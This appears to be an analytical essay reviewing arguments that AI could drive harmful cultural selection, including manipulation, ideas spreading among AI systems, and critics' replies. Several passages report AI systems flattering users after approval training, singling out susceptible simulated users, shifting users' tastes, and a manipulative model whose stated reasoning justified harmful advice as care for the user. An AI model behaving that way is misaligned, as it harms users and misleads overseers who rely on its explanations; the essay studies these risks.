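Kulveit and colleagues argue that more capable AI would strengthen selection that operates regardless of goodness. If attention brings rewards, more capable systems will be better at getting it. This can happen without anyone intending harm or any AI system rebelling.

They expect AI to search more effectively for psychological weak points. Companies already use user tests and recommenders to make content harder to put down, and AI could explore far more possibilities, including conspiracy theories and uncompromising moral doctrines. People would often gladly adopt such systems, since AI can offer affection, patience and tutoring to those who can't easily get them from others.

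Researchers have measured parts of this. Training on approval made a real chatbot more flattering, and it led small models to single out susceptible simulated users. The claim that AI will find doctrines that lastingly change many people's moral views is a projection. The feed experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X give little guidance because they rearranged posts that people had written instead of generating new ones for each reader.

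Kulveit and colleagues also expect societies to have less time to build what they call cultural "antibodies". People have slowly learned to be wary of spam and crude propaganda bots, and would have to learn the same about convincing fake videos and artificial romantic partners. If people take ten years to learn to resist a new kind of manipulation, and a new kind appears every five years, then at any time they face two kinds they have not yet learned to resist. If a new kind appears every six months, they face twenty. The number returns to two if people learn to resist each kind within a year, so the outcome depends on whether AI speeds up this learning as much as it speeds up the arrival of new kinds of manipulation. Nobody has measured either speed. The GPT-4o episode shows that people can notice a crude change in two days, but they might take far longer to notice a subtle one that affects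 2% of users.

Their last concern is that AI systems could come to carry ideas themselves. Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author, illustrates this in *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* with a case from southern Africa. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman named Nongqawuse prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise, bring better cattle and drive out the British. A cattle disease was spreading, which made the prophecy more believable. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and some 40,000 people starved. The belief then disappeared along with the community that had held it.

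Kulveit compares this with a disease so deadly that it kills its hosts before they can infect others, which limits its spread. That limit doesn't apply when a germ lives mainly in another species, because killing the occasional human hardly affects how it spreads. Similarly, an idea that passed mainly between AI systems could survive even if it ruined the people who adopted it. The failure of communities with ruinous norms, which is the usual check in human culture, would no longer stop it.

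Ideas already pass through AI in small ways. In 2024 Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, apparently because of an eleven-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist made the pizza and wrote about it, and AI systems then cited her article when recommending an eighth of a cup of glue. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stranger case from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. People wrote about Sydney so much that it entered later training data, and a few lines of instructions can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

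Neither case did much harm, and in both, people did much of the copying by writing about what the AI had produced. The cases show that an idea can go from AI to people and back again. It is still only a prediction that an idea could last for years among AI systems with little human help.

### Indifference is not hostility

A commenter on Kulveit's essay objects that its argument proves too much. Most ideas don't depend on Xhosa people to spread, so by Kulveit's reasoning the world's culture should have become as harmful to the Xhosa as possible. Yet they now number more than nine million. Another commenter replies that ideas that don't depend on a group have no tendency to harm it.

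Suppose a variant ruins half of the people who adopt it, and ruined people stop passing it on. The more of the variant's copying goes through people, the more this reduces its spread.

| Share of copying that goes through people | Change in copies if the harm brings no advantage | Change if the harm also brings 10% more copies |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −45% | −35% |
| 5% | −2.5% | +7.5% |

When AI systems do most of the copying, a harmful variant depends less on human hosts, so harming them barely slows its spread. It still spreads slightly less than a harmless rival unless the harm somehow helps it.

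Kulveit therefore has to explain why being harmful would help an idea spread. He thinks direct self-destruction is unlikely, and that the more successful variants would persuade people to spend their resources on spreading those ideas through AI. A movement that convinced its followers to give their savings to computing centres that promote the movement would gain copies by making its followers poorer. The mechanism is coherent, and some human movements already raise money in a similar way. But it shows only that some harmful ideas would have an advantage, while others would just survive longer than they used to.

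### Missing mechanisms and missing opposition

Another commenter complains that writing on this subject stays abstract, and that the concrete mechanisms are either unconvincing or already well known. In reply, Kulveit lists several ways things could go wrong. People might come to believe that AI systems are humanity's rightful successors and hand over their wealth, or merge with AI in a way that leaves them as puppets. They might retreat into machines that provide constant pleasure. An AI-mediated culture might gradually restrict freedom to prevent harm, or an ideology might claim to have solved morality and demand sacrifices for more or less arbitrary projects.

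These examples differ a lot in how much they assume. Pleasure machines and mergers would need technology that doesn't exist. People could adopt the beliefs about successors or solved morality today, and many past ideologies have demanded sacrifices. Kulveit's list covers what people might come to believe, but not why those beliefs would outcompete rivals that leave their followers better off.

A third commenter proposes "spiralism", a set of ideas that grew out of users' conversations with chatbots, as an existing case. According to the commenter, its adherents help AI systems communicate online and opposed the retirement of GPT-4o. This resembles Kulveit's parasite because people spend effort to keep a model running. But the commenter only presumes that it harms them, and people can campaign for a product they like without being harmed by it.

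Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues more broadly that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that would restrain it. In his view, they portray a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people usually interpret a new technology, argue about it and organize against it. He expects resistance, political conflict and differences between countries to make events depart from a smooth trend.

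The GPT-4o rollback gives Jedlička some support, since users' reactions helped reverse a harmful change. But Kulveit and colleagues say more about opposition than he suggests. They acknowledge that people steer culture deliberately through education, criticism and content moderation, and their "antibodies" are a form of resistance, but they think resistance will come too slowly. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect opposition but doesn't estimate how quickly it would work, so the disagreement about speed remains.

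Organized opposition isn't always helpful either. Frightened people may support a bad policy or believe a false rumour about AI, and these can also spread because they hold attention. Guilbeault and colleagues give a reason to distrust any confident forecast, whether gloomy or reassuring. They point out that researchers measure a culture with the same kind of models that companies now release into it. Measurements can therefore become more precise while predictions get worse, because the models change what happens next. Guilbeault and colleagues compare this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but this is a proposed analogy, not an established law of culture.

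### Would this be worse than ordinary waste?

One of the essay's commenters argues that if AI systems remain under control, governments still hold elections and the police still prevent theft, people could lose their wealth to AI-made culture only by giving it away or spending it badly, which people have always done. On this view, the loss differs only in degree from ordinary waste. If someone would have used 1% of her fortune well and wasted the rest, she loses only that 1% when an AI-made ideology takes everything, while wiser choices would have gained her the other 99%. The commenter would rather help people and governments make better decisions than treat this as a special crisis.

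People would not necessarily use their resources well if AI left them alone, but ordinary waste differs from person to person. One man gambles, his neighbour buys a boat he never sails, and each can learn from the other's mistake. A belief selected for its power to spread could lead millions of people to make the same mistake at the same time, while believing it was no mistake. Kulveit remarks that if the Xhosa had held a vote, they would have voted to kill the cattle. Elections protect people from rulers who ignore their wishes, but protect them much less if the wishes themselves have changed.

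This matters more if AI makes people's errors more alike. A system that tailors its messages could give each person a different bad idea, which would look like ordinary waste. If many people rely on the same model, their errors are more likely to coincide, as they might have if OpenAI had kept the April 2025 update.

### Competition among AI systems

Unlike Kulveit, who sees a danger, Robin Hanson sees an opportunity, as he thinks that selection between human cultures has become too weak. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he observes that people resist letting markets control more of human life but seem willing to let them control much of the world of AI. Competition for profit could then select strongly among AI cultures and end their drift. He thinks this could fail if people loved AI enough to protect it from markets, or feared it enough to tie it to human culture by law.

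A commenter answers that the obvious way for an AI culture to adapt would be to cut humans out. Another points out that an "adaptive" culture could be one that is good at spreading, at making a profit for the owners of its AI systems, or at helping people survive and have children. These can conflict, and the second commenter notes that modern capitalist countries have low birth rates.

Competition would preserve human interests to the extent that profit depended on serving people, as it mostly does today. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70% of the American economy, so a company usually has to sell things people will pay for. If AI systems did most of the work and traded mainly with one another, profit would depend less on serving people. Hanson may be right that competition would end drift, in the sense that AI cultures would become good at surviving, but this would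 not make them good for people.

### A curator that listens

The most hopeful reply is that better AI could measure what people want more accurately than clicks do. A capable assistant could ask a person what she wanted from her evening, remember that she regretted the last three hours of videos, and find or write something that suited her better. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, it could serve her reflective self. Language models can already re-rank a feed by values its reader has chosen, and people can often recognize the re-ranked feed.

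After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also planned to let users choose between several personalities and to explore democratic ways of setting the default.

Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a thumbs-up, since a person may enjoy flattery today and resent its consequences next month. But it brings back the incentive that worried Russell, because a system optimizing over months can raise satisfaction either by helping someone or by shifting her tastes, as the long-run recommender did in Carroll and colleagues' simulation.

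A company also can't simply rely on the curator's explanations of its own choices. When Williams and colleagues had their manipulative model write out its reasoning, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reaches its answers, but a reader who trusted them would have concluded that the model cared about the user.

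A fairer test would use judgements that the system did not influence. Researchers could ask people what they hoped to get from a curator, assign them at random to different curators or none, and ask them some months after they stopped using it whether their time had been well spent. If they still thought so, and friends who had never used the system agreed, that would be good evidence that the curator served reflective wants. A company would also have to keep those answers out of the training data, or the next version would learn to produce them.
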